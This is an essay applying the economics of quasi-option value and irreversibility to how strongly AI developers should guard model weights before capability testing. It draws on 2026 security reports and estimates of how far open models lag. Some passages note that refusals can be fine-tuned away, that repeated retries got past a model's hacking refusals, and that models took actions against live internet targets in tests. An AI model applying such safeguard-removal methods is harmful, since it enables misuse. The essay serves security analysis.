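# Irreversibility and quasi-option value as a case for precautionary security of AI model weights

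## What has to be decided before a model's capabilities are known?

In economics, quasi-option value is the value of expected information to someone who has not yet taken an irreversible step. Economists usually illustrate it with environmental decisions, such as whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. A government that waits a year can learn more about what lives in the valley and still flood it, but it cannot undo the flooding. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when a loss would be permanent, the expectation of learning more favours keeping options open, which economists now call the irreversibility effect.

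Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI models face a similar choice each time they train one, because they must decide how heavily to guard the model before anybody knows what it can do. If a thief copies it in the meantime and it later proves dangerous, the developer has no obvious way to take the copy back. It is harder to say whether the choices are similar enough for the 1974 result to apply. That depends partly on what a thief would take, when the thief could take it, and how well developers guard it today.

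### What a thief takes, and when

A model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude consists mostly of *weights*, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. The largest models have a trillion or more. Researchers at RAND describe weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The program that runs them is short by comparison, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware to run them more or less has the model. They also avoid the cost of making it, which is billions of dollars according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report on the risk of theft.

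The thief also escapes many of the developer's safeguards, because they sit outside the weights. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to invited organisations. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with a broader set of classifiers (separate programs that watch the traffic and block dangerous requests). The two models had identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about the risk report that Anthropic published that month. So anyone who stole the public model's weights would have had the restricted model too. Training does put some refusals into the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can remove those refusals with further training.

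A developer can end stolen access to a model by cancelling the key, but it cannot cancel a copy of the weights on someone else's computer. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic got hold of a key that let them use several models, including an early version of Mythos, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to ai.rud.is, and nobody reached the weights.

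Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the developer periodically saves a snapshot of the weights so that a hardware failure does not wipe out the run. A late snapshot is a working model, and a thief can copy it. Most *capability evaluations*, which test what the model can do, including dangerous tasks such as hacking or helping with biological weapons, come later. Developers can test the snapshots too, but an early result may tell them little about the finished model. The *pre-evaluation period* is the time when weights exist and could be stolen, but nobody has yet established the model's capabilities.

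The public may know nothing about a model during that time. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) reports that by early December the company had set a 14-day interval between the end of a frontier model's training and its first use in research. The weights are already complete throughout that interval.

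It is less clear when the period ends. Writing about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, earlier models in its range, Anthropic conceded that confidently ruling out one of its danger thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Testing also continues to produce new findings. Before Mythos 5 went to outside users, Anthropic's own evaluations had found a large increase in hacking ability. Then in late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran one challenge 122 times across several models, with the usual safeguards off and internet access on. In ten of the runs a model took action against real targets on the live internet, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions that ai.rud.is lists. A thief would run the model under similar conditions, which testers can only set up once the weights exist. So the uncertainty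 is probably greatest at the start and declines gradually, with some remaining for months.

### Five levels of protection

The standard scale for securing model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop. Defining levels by attacker is sensible because stopping an amateur does not show that a defence would stop an intelligence service. The measures in the table are only typical, and a real programme at any level needs many more.

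| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step log-ins, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Encryption of stored weights, break-in tests by outside specialists |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A small number of central copies, approval by two people for any access to them |
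| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-backed hackers | Separation from outside networks, strict control of suppliers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated facilities, physical limits on how fast data can leave |

Capping outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights can protect them even after an attacker has got in. A trillion weights at two bytes each make a file of two terabytes. Copying that file out takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second, but about 185 days if the developer caps traffic at one megabit a second, which gives the defenders half a year to notice the theft. These speeds are illustrative and aren't based on any developer's actual caps. The cap also slows legitimate work, since researchers want to move large files too.

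That sort of friction is the main drawback of the upper security levels. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at both OpenAI and Anthropic, says that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from external networks, tightening control of the supply chain and restricting what employees can access. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these steps could also slow model development. Without such drawbacks, every developer would choose SL5 from the first day of training, and there would be little to decide.

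### Where protection stands in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the story. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that neither company was fully at SL3. The newsletter attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier developers in general at roughly the same level.

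Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the assessments, and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact grade, since an outsider can miss weaknesses as easily as controls that are in place. It matters much less to whether Anthropic could keep out states, because the company had already said in its August risk report that its safeguards were not meant to cover sophisticated insiders, or nation-state attackers who chain together "zero-day" flaws (ones that the software's makers do not yet know about). It added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the standard needed to stop such attackers. By Faisal's account, it also said that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, which dates from May 2025, or more capable ones.

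Since May 2025, when it introduced its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic has aimed to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The standard's measures include caps on outgoing data and two-party authorisation. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, having previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so the narrower scope may be part of why reviewers would put the company slightly below that level, though nobody has published the reasoning behind the grade. The August report lists ten controls on the weights, and ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of them.

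There is less evidence about OpenAI's security: the newspaper's report, Rosen's judgement, and a break-in in September 2026. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into the company with the help of a rival's model. Breaking into a company falls well short of stealing its weights, so the incident does not settle OpenAI's grade, but it makes one well above SL3 less plausible.

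EconoTimes points out that the grade applies to the company, not to any particular model. A model still in training may be better protected than average because fewer people use it, or worse protected because researchers constantly move its snapshots around, and people outside the company don't know which is true.

The gap may well widen. Anthropic expects defence to get harder as it takes on computing sites of uneven security and as models improve faster than defences do. It also says that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as the safer ways of getting at a model's abilities become harder, because developers check their customers more closely and do more to stop people from imitating a model by collecting its answers.

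### The precautionary claim

A developer about to train a new model has roughly two policies to choose from. It can guard the weights at about today's level, run the tests, and tighten security if the results are alarming. Or it can treat the weights as dangerous from the first snapshot and relax security if the results are reassuring. The second policy wastes money and research time if the model turns out to be ordinary. The first fails if the model is dangerous and someone steals the weights before the test results arrive, because tightening security then protects only the copies the developer still has.

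The precautionary claim is that this asymmetry gives the developer a reason to lean towards the second policy, beyond the harm it expects from a theft. The claim rests on five premises.

1. The loss is permanent. Once a thief has a copy, nothing that the developer does later restores the position it was in before.
2. The size of the loss is uncertain. The model may be little better than ones that anybody can download, or it may be able to do something that nobody had planned for. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries at leading AI companies posed a significant threat to cryptographic systems. American authorities also said, according to ynet, that the threat was neither immediate nor widespread. The same theft can be a commercial nuisance or a national emergency, depending on what is in the file.
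3. Information is coming. Tests and experience will narrow the uncertainty within weeks or months, and they will do so whether or not the developer guards the weights closely.
4. The information can change what the developer does. A developer that would stay at SL3 whatever the tests showed gains nothing, for this purpose, from running them.
5. The developer can relax the protective step later. It can lift a cap on outgoing data in an afternoon. It cannot so easily recover the price of an isolated data centre, or six months of slower research.

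None of these is obviously true of weight theft, and the fifth looks doubtful. If the protection is also hard to undo, the developer risks a permanent mistake whether or not it adopts the protection, and the case for caution weakens or even reverses.

This claim is different from the simpler claim that the expected loss is large, though the two are easy to confuse. In an invented example, a model has a one in ten chance of being dangerous. Its theft would do 1,000 units of harm if it is dangerous and none if it isn't, so the expected harm from a theft is 100 units. Stronger security that lowers the chance of a theft before the tests by 20 percentage points would prevent 20 units of expected harm, which makes it worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to 15 units. This calculation doesn't involve learning, and the result would be the same if the model's abilities were never discovered.

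Two developers might both face those numbers. One will never find out what its model can do, so it has to choose a level of protection for the model's whole life and will either overspend on an ordinary model or leave a dangerous one exposed. The other gets reliable test results in a month and can fit its later protection to them. A model that hasn't been stolen by the end of the month is worth more to the second developer, because that developer will know how to handle it. The second developer therefore loses more from a theft during the month, and quasi-option value measures the additional reason this gives it to pay for protection until the results arrive.

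Most public comments in December 2026 made the plain argument. Rosen says that the companies' defences fall well below what is needed against an attacker like China, and Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, complains that the labs' spending on security does not match what they say about risk. Both points hold whether or not anyone expects to learn more later. Anyone already convinced by the plain argument does not need the precautionary one, which matters in closer cases, where the model will probably turn out to be ordinary and the security is expensive.

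Nevo and colleagues make a different argument, based on lead time. If AI systems improve quickly over a few years, they argue, adequate security will require immediate investment, well beyond what developers seem likely to make by default. This is also a reason to act before the capabilities are known, but it would hold even if they were perfectly predictable, because security takes time to build. Lead time still bears on the fourth premise. A developer that needs two years to get from SL3 to SL4 cannot respond to an alarming test result by moving to SL4 next week. It can stop training, or shut the model down and delete its copies. If it is unwilling to do either, the test result will not change much.

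## What did Arrow, Fisher and Henry prove?

A government agency that wants to dam a valley would normally add up the benefits and costs over the life of the dam, use an average wherever a figure is uncertain, and build if the benefits exceed the costs. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how this method changes when the environmental cost is uncertain. They found that in certain important cases the uncertainty reduces the project's net benefits, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the project. The result depends on what the agency could have done with later information if it had not yet built the dam, and it holds even if the agency doesn't dislike risk.

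### The wild valley

The value of undeveloped land is usually the hardest figure to estimate. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, give the example of a wild relative of corn found in a remote, mountainous part of Mexico that was due for development. The grass is perennial, while farmers have to replant corn every year. Fisher and Krutilla estimate that a successful hybrid could save American farmers around $4 billion a year, though they call the number highly conjectural. Anyone appraising the development a year before the discovery would probably have left the grass out.

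The two choices also differ in whether they can be reversed. Fisher and Krutilla compare preserving the geysers in Yellowstone National Park for visitors with using their steam to generate electricity. If Congress preserves them, a later Congress can still change the law and build power stations. But power stations built now would gradually drain the underground pressure until the geysers stopped permanently.

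Now suppose the agency expects biologists to survey the valley over the next ten years. It can act on the results only if it has not yet built the dam. An appraisal based on averages undervalues waiting, because it assumes that an agency that waits will make the same choice in ten years whatever the biologists report.

Arrow and Fisher expressed the correction as an amount of money, which is the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a shadow tax on development, a charge that exists only in the appraisal. The tax is just large enough to make an agency that ignores future information choose as if it had considered it. A subsidy of the same size for preservation would work equally well.

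Henry's paper, published the same year, gave the irreversibility effect its name. Economists usually state his result in terms of choices instead of amounts. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) state it this way: a rational person who expects more information before making later choices will take a less irreversible position today. They also tested whether people actually behave as the theorem implies they should, using portfolio and investment decisions in a laboratory, and found strong evidence that they do.

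### What the result assumes

The original results cover choices that are all-or-nothing, either inherently or because benefits are linear. If each hectare of the valley has the same value as any other to a developer, and the same is true for conservationists, it is best to develop all of the valley or none of it. The results can fail when an agency has good reasons to choose an intermediate option.

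Neither argument depends on risk aversion. Even an agency that cares only about the average outcome has a reason to wait, because it will do better on average if it decides after the survey than before.

The information also has to arrive whether or not the agency develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, call this a very important assumption. They think it reasonable for wild land, since people learn about a plant's medicinal properties by studying it rather than by flooding its habitat. It would be a poor assumption for an offshore oil field, where a company has to drill some wells to find out whether there is any oil.

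An irreversible project, such as a dam, is still worth building today if it is profitable enough. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, and that one should then weigh the reduced benefits against the costs in the usual way.

### The model in two periods

The economist Christian Traeger gives the clearest modern version of the argument in *What's the Option?* (2013). His model has two periods, with one yes-or-no choice in each. The variable x₁ is 1 if the agency develops the valley in the first period and 0 if it preserves it, and x₂ is defined the same way for the second period. Development is irreversible, so x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1. If x₁ = 0, the agency can still choose either value for x₂.

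The agency's welfare is u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second. Here θ (theta) stands for whatever the agency doesn't know at the start, such as the value of the plants in the valley. The agency learns θ between the two periods. E means the expected value, which is the average over all possible values of θ, weighted by how likely they are.

What preservation is worth in the first period depends on what the agency expects to be able to do in the second. Traeger defines three values, with letters for learning, postponing and now-or-never:

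- Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]. The agency preserves the valley, learns θ, and then makes the better choice of x₂.
- Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]. The agency preserves the valley and can develop it later, but has to choose x₂ without learning anything.
- Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]. The agency has to develop now or never, so if it preserves the valley today it preserves it for good.

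The first two formulas differ only in the order of "E" and "max". In the first, the agency finds the best choice for each possible θ and then averages the results. In the second, it averages first and then picks the one choice that does best on average. The first value can never be smaller than the second, because an agency that learns θ can still make the choice it would have made without knowing it. This is a case of Jensen's inequality.

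Developing now has the value V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)] with or without learning, because development is irreversible and leaves the agency no choice in the second period. If the agency could undo the development for free, learning would help it after either choice, and there would be no general reason for learning to favour preservation.

The theorem follows from comparing two decision rules. An agency that will learn nothing should develop now if V(1) is greater than Vᵖ(0). An agency that will learn θ should develop now only if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0), a condition that is at least as hard to satisfy. So the prospect of learning can turn a decision to develop into a decision to wait, but never the reverse. This is true even though the survey may well show that the valley is worth less than people thought.

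The remaining definitions are differences between these values. The *net present value*, or NPV, is what the ordinary appraisal calculates, namely the value of developing now compared with never developing:

NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0)

Quasi-option value (QOV) is the gain from learning, given that the agency has preserved the valley for now:

QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)

*Simple option value* (SOV) is Traeger's name for the gain from being able to develop later even if nothing new comes to light:

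SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)

Neither option value can be negative, since an extra choice or an extra piece of information can't make the agency worse off. Adding them together cancels Vᵖ(0) and leaves Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0). The agency should develop now if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0), and subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both sides of that condition turns it into a rule:

Develop now only if NPV > QOV + SOV

The ordinary rule is to develop if NPV is greater than zero. This gives the wrong answer when NPV is positive but smaller than the sum of the two option values. In that range the project is worth doing, but it is worth more if the agency waits.

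Quasi-option value can also be zero. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, finds that this happens if all the possible news favours development or all of it favours preservation, because the agency would then make the same choice whatever it heard. The fourth premise of the precautionary claim about model weights rules out this case by assuming that test results can change what the developer does.

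### Two examples with numbers

In Traeger's first example, a project costs 1 unit now and then pays either 2 units or nothing, with equal probability. Its expected payoff is 1, so its NPV is zero and the ordinary rule does not determine whether to go ahead.

If the agency postpones the project by one period, it multiplies all later costs and benefits by a discount factor β (beta), which is a little below 1 because later benefits are worth less today. Without learning, the postponed project also breaks even on average, so SOV is zero. With learning, the agency goes ahead only if it finds that the project will pay 2. It then makes a profit of β half the time and nothing the other half, so its expected gain is ½β.

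This gain comes entirely from learning, so QOV = ½β. That is greater than the NPV of zero, so the agency should wait. QOV is also the expected loss that learning avoids, because without learning the agency would have a one in two chance of losing β.

Traeger then lowers the good payoff from 2 to 1½. The NPV falls to −¼, while QOV is still positive at ¼β. The agency can now make the right choice today without considering QOV, because it would not build under the ordinary NPV rule anyway. QOV changes the decision only when the NPV of the irreversible step is positive or zero.

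The second example raises the good payoff to 4. The expected payoff is now 2, so the NPV is 1. If the agency postponed the project without learning anything, it would make β on average, so the SOV is β. Because β is below 1, an agency that expected to learn nothing would build immediately.

Learning again saves the agency from a loss of β with probability one half, so QOV is still ½β. The two option values add up to 1½β, which is greater than the NPV of 1 only if β is above two thirds. The agency should wait in that case, and build now if β is lower. At a discount rate of 4% a year, β falls to two thirds after about ten years, so the agency should wait for a survey that takes five years but not for one that takes fifteen.

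Fisher and Hanemann (1989) offer a more realistic, though still partly hypothetical, case based on a wild grass related to corn. They assume that preserving the grass has a 25% chance of producing any benefit, worth at most $6.82 billion, while development has a 90% chance of producing a benefit, worth at most $7 billion. The expected benefit in the future period is $3.11 billion for development and $0.76 billion for preservation.

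Even so, the option value comes to $328 million. The agency should develop immediately only if that would bring in at least $328 million more during the first period than preservation would. An agency that ignored learning would develop for any gain. The option value is about a tenth of the expected future benefit of development, so it could change the decision only if it was close. The figure depends heavily on the probabilities that Fisher and Hanemann chose.

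### How much is the information worth?

*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that quasi-option value is not quite the same as the value of information, although the value of information in the whole decision sets a bound on it. Fisher and Hanemann explain in their paper of the same year that this is a lower bound, so quasi-option value is never less than the value of information in the whole decision.

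Quasi-option value is what information is worth to an agency that has already decided not to develop in the first period. The value of information in the whole decision is what the same information is worth to an agency that can still choose whether to develop then. It is therefore the difference in value between the best plan with learning and the best plan without it.

If the agency would wait with or without the information, the value of the information equals QOV. If it would develop immediately in both cases, the information is worth nothing because the agency will never use it, but QOV may still be positive. If it waits only because it expects the information, it benefits from the information but gives up the profit from developing immediately, so its overall gain is smaller than QOV.

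Traeger's second example shows the difference between QOV and the value of information. If β is 0.9, QOV is 0.45, but the information raises the agency's best result by only 0.35, from 1 to 1.35. If β is 0.5, QOV is 0.25, but the information is worth nothing because the agency should build now.

A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. The economist Myrick Freeman had questioned whether quasi-option value was always positive, and in 1985 Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation. The net benefit can be negative, as it is in Traeger's example when β is 0.5. Similarly, expecting new test results is not enough reason for an AI developer to pay for stronger security. The developer has to compare the option value with the cost.

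### The Dixit-Pindyck value

Economists who study business investment have a separate concept with a similar name. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised it in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, which treats the chance to invest in a factory much like a financial option to buy a share. Their option value is the net gain from being able to postpone an irreversible investment and learn, compared with having to decide now or never. In Traeger's notation:

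DPOV = max{Vˡ(0), V(1)} − max{Vⁿ(0), V(1)}

In 2000 Fisher argued that the Dixit-Pindyck option value was equivalent to the quasi-option value. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and the value of postponement without any learning. The second part is often negative, because delaying a profitable project costs money.

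Dixit and Pindyck's book gives the example of a factory that costs $1,600 and can make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. From next year the price will be either $300 or $100 permanently, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works out both option values for this factory. Building now is worth $600, committing now to build next year is worth $545, and planning to build next year only if the price rises is worth $773.

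Quasi-option value compares the two plans that involve waiting, so it is $227. The Dixit-Pindyck value compares waiting and learning with building now, so it is $173. The difference of about $55 (the figures are rounded) is what the investor loses by starting a year late.

| Project | NPV | SOV | QOV | Dixit-Pindyck value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traeger's first example, β = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Wait |
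| Traeger's second example, β = 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Wait |
| Traeger's second example, β = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Act now |
| Widget factory | $600 | $545 | $227 | $173 | Wait |

The Dixit-Pindyck value is more convenient for someone who only wants to know whether to wait. Waiting is best if the value is positive, and the ordinary rule applies if it is zero. Traeger recommends quasi-option value, together with simple option value, to anyone who also wants to see the trade-offs, because it separates the gain from learning from the cost of delay. The 2015 paper concludes that quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work. For the precautionary claim, however, quasi-option value is the more useful of the two, because the dispute is about the gain from learning.

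Hanemann's lower bound holds under the definition of the value of information that he and Fisher use. They measure it against the best plan without learning, which may include acting later. The 2015 paper also says that Hanemann was wrong about the bound, since the Dixit-Pindyck value is sometimes larger than the quasi-option value. This can happen when a project would lose money today but will probably become profitable by next year. But the objection equates the Dixit-Pindyck value with the value of information, although the Dixit-Pindyck value is measured against a choice of now or never.

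Even official guidance mixes up the names. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines the term as the value of waiting minus the value of either developing now or preserving for ever, whichever is larger. When waiting is the best choice, that is the Dixit-Pindyck value. A reader who finds a figure for "quasi-option value" in a policy document should check which comparison produced it.

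### The older option value

An even older idea is called simply "option value." The economist Burton Weisbrod introduced it in 1964, and it concerns consumers' willingness to pay for access to something they may never use. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, retell his example of a privately owned park with giant sequoias. Suppose the owner charges every visitor the most that visitor would pay and still loses money. Closing the park could still be inefficient, because people who might want to visit one day would pay something now to keep that possibility, and the owner has no way to charge them.

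Later economists interpreted this extra payment as a kind of insurance premium, equal to the difference between what a cautious person would pay for guaranteed access and the average benefit they can expect from it. It therefore depends on risk aversion, unlike quasi-option value. Fisher and Krutilla point out that it can also be negative, because preservation has risks of its own, such as floods in a valley without a dam or blackouts in a region without a power station.

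Weisbrod's option value does not depend on learning. A hiker may pay to keep the park open even if she will never know more about her future tastes than she does today. A completely risk-neutral agency can have quasi-option value, but only if it expects to learn something. Reiling and Anderson complained as early as 1980 that people confused the two concepts, and suggested giving each its own name.

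### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a rule for policy rather than a quantity. In one well-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle clearly resembles the 1974 result, since both mention irreversibility and concern decisions that people must make before they know all the facts.

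But the principle doesn't require anyone to expect better information. It would also apply to a danger that scientists could never understand, where quasi-option value would be zero. It also doesn't specify how much precaution is enough. The 1974 result does, at least in theory, because it produces a number to compare with the cost of waiting.

Sunstein (2010) observes that irreversibility is poorly defined in this context, since time only runs forwards and any loss is in a sense irreversible. He suggests that it could be understood more precisely as the value of precautionary steps that maintain flexibility. On that reading, the 1974 result provides a justification for part of the precautionary principle, covering cases where people will learn more and can act on what they learn.

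### Counting the permanence twice

The ordinary NPV calculation already accounts for a loss being permanent, so quasi-option value does not add anything for that. In Traeger's model, the payoff from development is the present value of all its later effects. If flooding the valley destroys something worth $1 million a year, the NPV counts that $1 million for every future year.

The same applies to the hypothetical theft in the previous section, which does 1,000 units of harm if the model is dangerous. That figure has to include all the harm that the thieves, and anyone they pass the copy to, will do with it in later years. Raising it to 1,500 because a theft is permanent would count some of that harm twice.

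Quasi-option value measures the loss of the chance to respond to new information. In Traeger's first example, removing only the learning reduces the quasi-option value from ½β to zero, even though the project remains just as irreversible.

A second way to double-count is to add quasi-option value to a calculation that already allows for learning. Suppose a developer draws a decision tree that includes the chance of a theft before the tests, each possible test result, and the best response to each result. The best plan in that tree already reflects the benefit of learning, so adding a further sum for quasi-option value exaggerates the case for security.

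Fisher and Hanemann, though critics of Freeman, accepted his view that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, not a separate benefit to add to it. Freeman and colleagues wrote in a later textbook, quoted in the OECD chapter, that someone who already knows how to make the best sequence of decisions has no reason to calculate quasi-option value. The calculation is useful for correcting an appraisal that ignored learning, or for showing how much of the case for caution depends on learning.

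## Is the theft of model weights irreversible?

The first premise of the precautionary claim is that the loss is permanent. In Traeger's model, a dam built in the first period is still there in the second. A thief can also keep stolen weights for good, but the harm may not last as long. AI models go out of date within months, and a stolen model may be worth little once anybody can download a better one.

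### Why nobody can take the copy back

The theft of model weights is usually irreversible because nobody can be sure of having found every copy. A thief who hands back the weights may have kept another copy on a disconnected drive, and the developer has no way to check. By contrast, a museum that recovers a stolen painting is roughly as well off as before. A theft of weights can be contained only in narrow cases, such as when the developer interrupts the copying before it finishes or police arrest an employee who still has the only drive.

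Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, show what happens once weights leave a developer's control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that ran only on servers the company controlled. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

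The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that a developer that releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, improve the safeguards, choose its users or withdraw the model. Theft takes away the same powers. Thieves will probably keep their copy private, so fewer people can misuse it than if the developer had published it. But outsiders can study a published model and prepare for it, while a developer may never find out about a theft.

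A thief can also train away any refusals in the weights, usually by *fine-tuning*, which here means training the model a little further on examples where it complies. People have already done this to thousands of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make the process burdensome. Sometimes a thief would not need to fine-tune. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers tried again a few times.

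Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better, because there is then less to extract from the model. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, but also one in which it failed. They consider it an open question whether the method can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. The developer also has to decide before training what to leave out, without yet knowing which of the model's abilities will be dangerous.

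### How far behind are open models?

The loss from a theft is the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened without it. If anyone will be able to download an equally capable model in six months, the thief has gained a six-month lead. Once the open model arrives, the theft makes little further difference, though the world is no safer. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, by using the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar, and a theft shortens that time.

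Several groups estimated the lag in 2026, mostly by taking an open model's test scores and finding when a closed model first matched them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute, used general indexes of ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a single Chinese model in five subjects. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) based its estimate on the length of tasks that models can complete. AISI and a second Epoch AI analysis, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at hacking.

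| Source | Month in 2026 | Open models | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Leading models | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
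| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's set, which included unpublished tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a similar pattern across 17 tests, with a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. A thief would want the model for real tasks, so the longer estimates may be the better guide.

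It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months for models released in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in the summer of 2026, but Barry's figure from October is near the top of the newer range. In Raschka's estimates, which go back to 2024, most major open models were 2–6 months behind on the day of their release.

All these estimates start from the day the closed model became public. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Someone who steals weights during the pre-evaluation period therefore gets the usual lead plus the time until the developer would have released the model.

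An average can also hide a large gap in one dangerous skill. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, then a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choosing, which the strongest closed models did in 20 of the 41 cases on average and Kimi K3 did in none.

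But such gaps can close quickly. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test of long hacking operations on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did too within a few months.

### Copying a model without stealing it

Rivals can also get part of a model's ability through *distillation*, training one model on the answers of another. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US agencies accused China-based companies of doing this to American frontier models. Anthropic argued in July that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, though not level with them. Anthropic has a commercial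 interest in the subject because it sells the models that rivals are copying, but its figure is in line with the independent estimates of the lag.

If rivals already get most of a model's abilities through distillation, stealing the weights gives them only the rest, but that may include the most dangerous abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much worse at hacking than the leading American models. This is only a hypothesis, but it is plausible, because a developer that blocks dangerous answers also keeps them from anyone collecting answers to train on.

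Distillation also requires querying the model. Outsiders usually can't do that before its release, so distillation is a poor substitute for theft in the pre-evaluation period.

### Do thieves have enough chips?

A thief also needs hardware to run the model. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding a two-terabyte model would take about 15 of them. That many chips would be too expensive for most amateurs, but a criminal group could rent them and a state could easily afford them.

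Using a stolen model at large scale is much harder. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts China's share of the computing power installed worldwide since 2022 at about 10%, against 72% for the United States. A Chinese thief might therefore struggle to offer a stolen model to millions of customers, or to run enough copies to speed up its own research.

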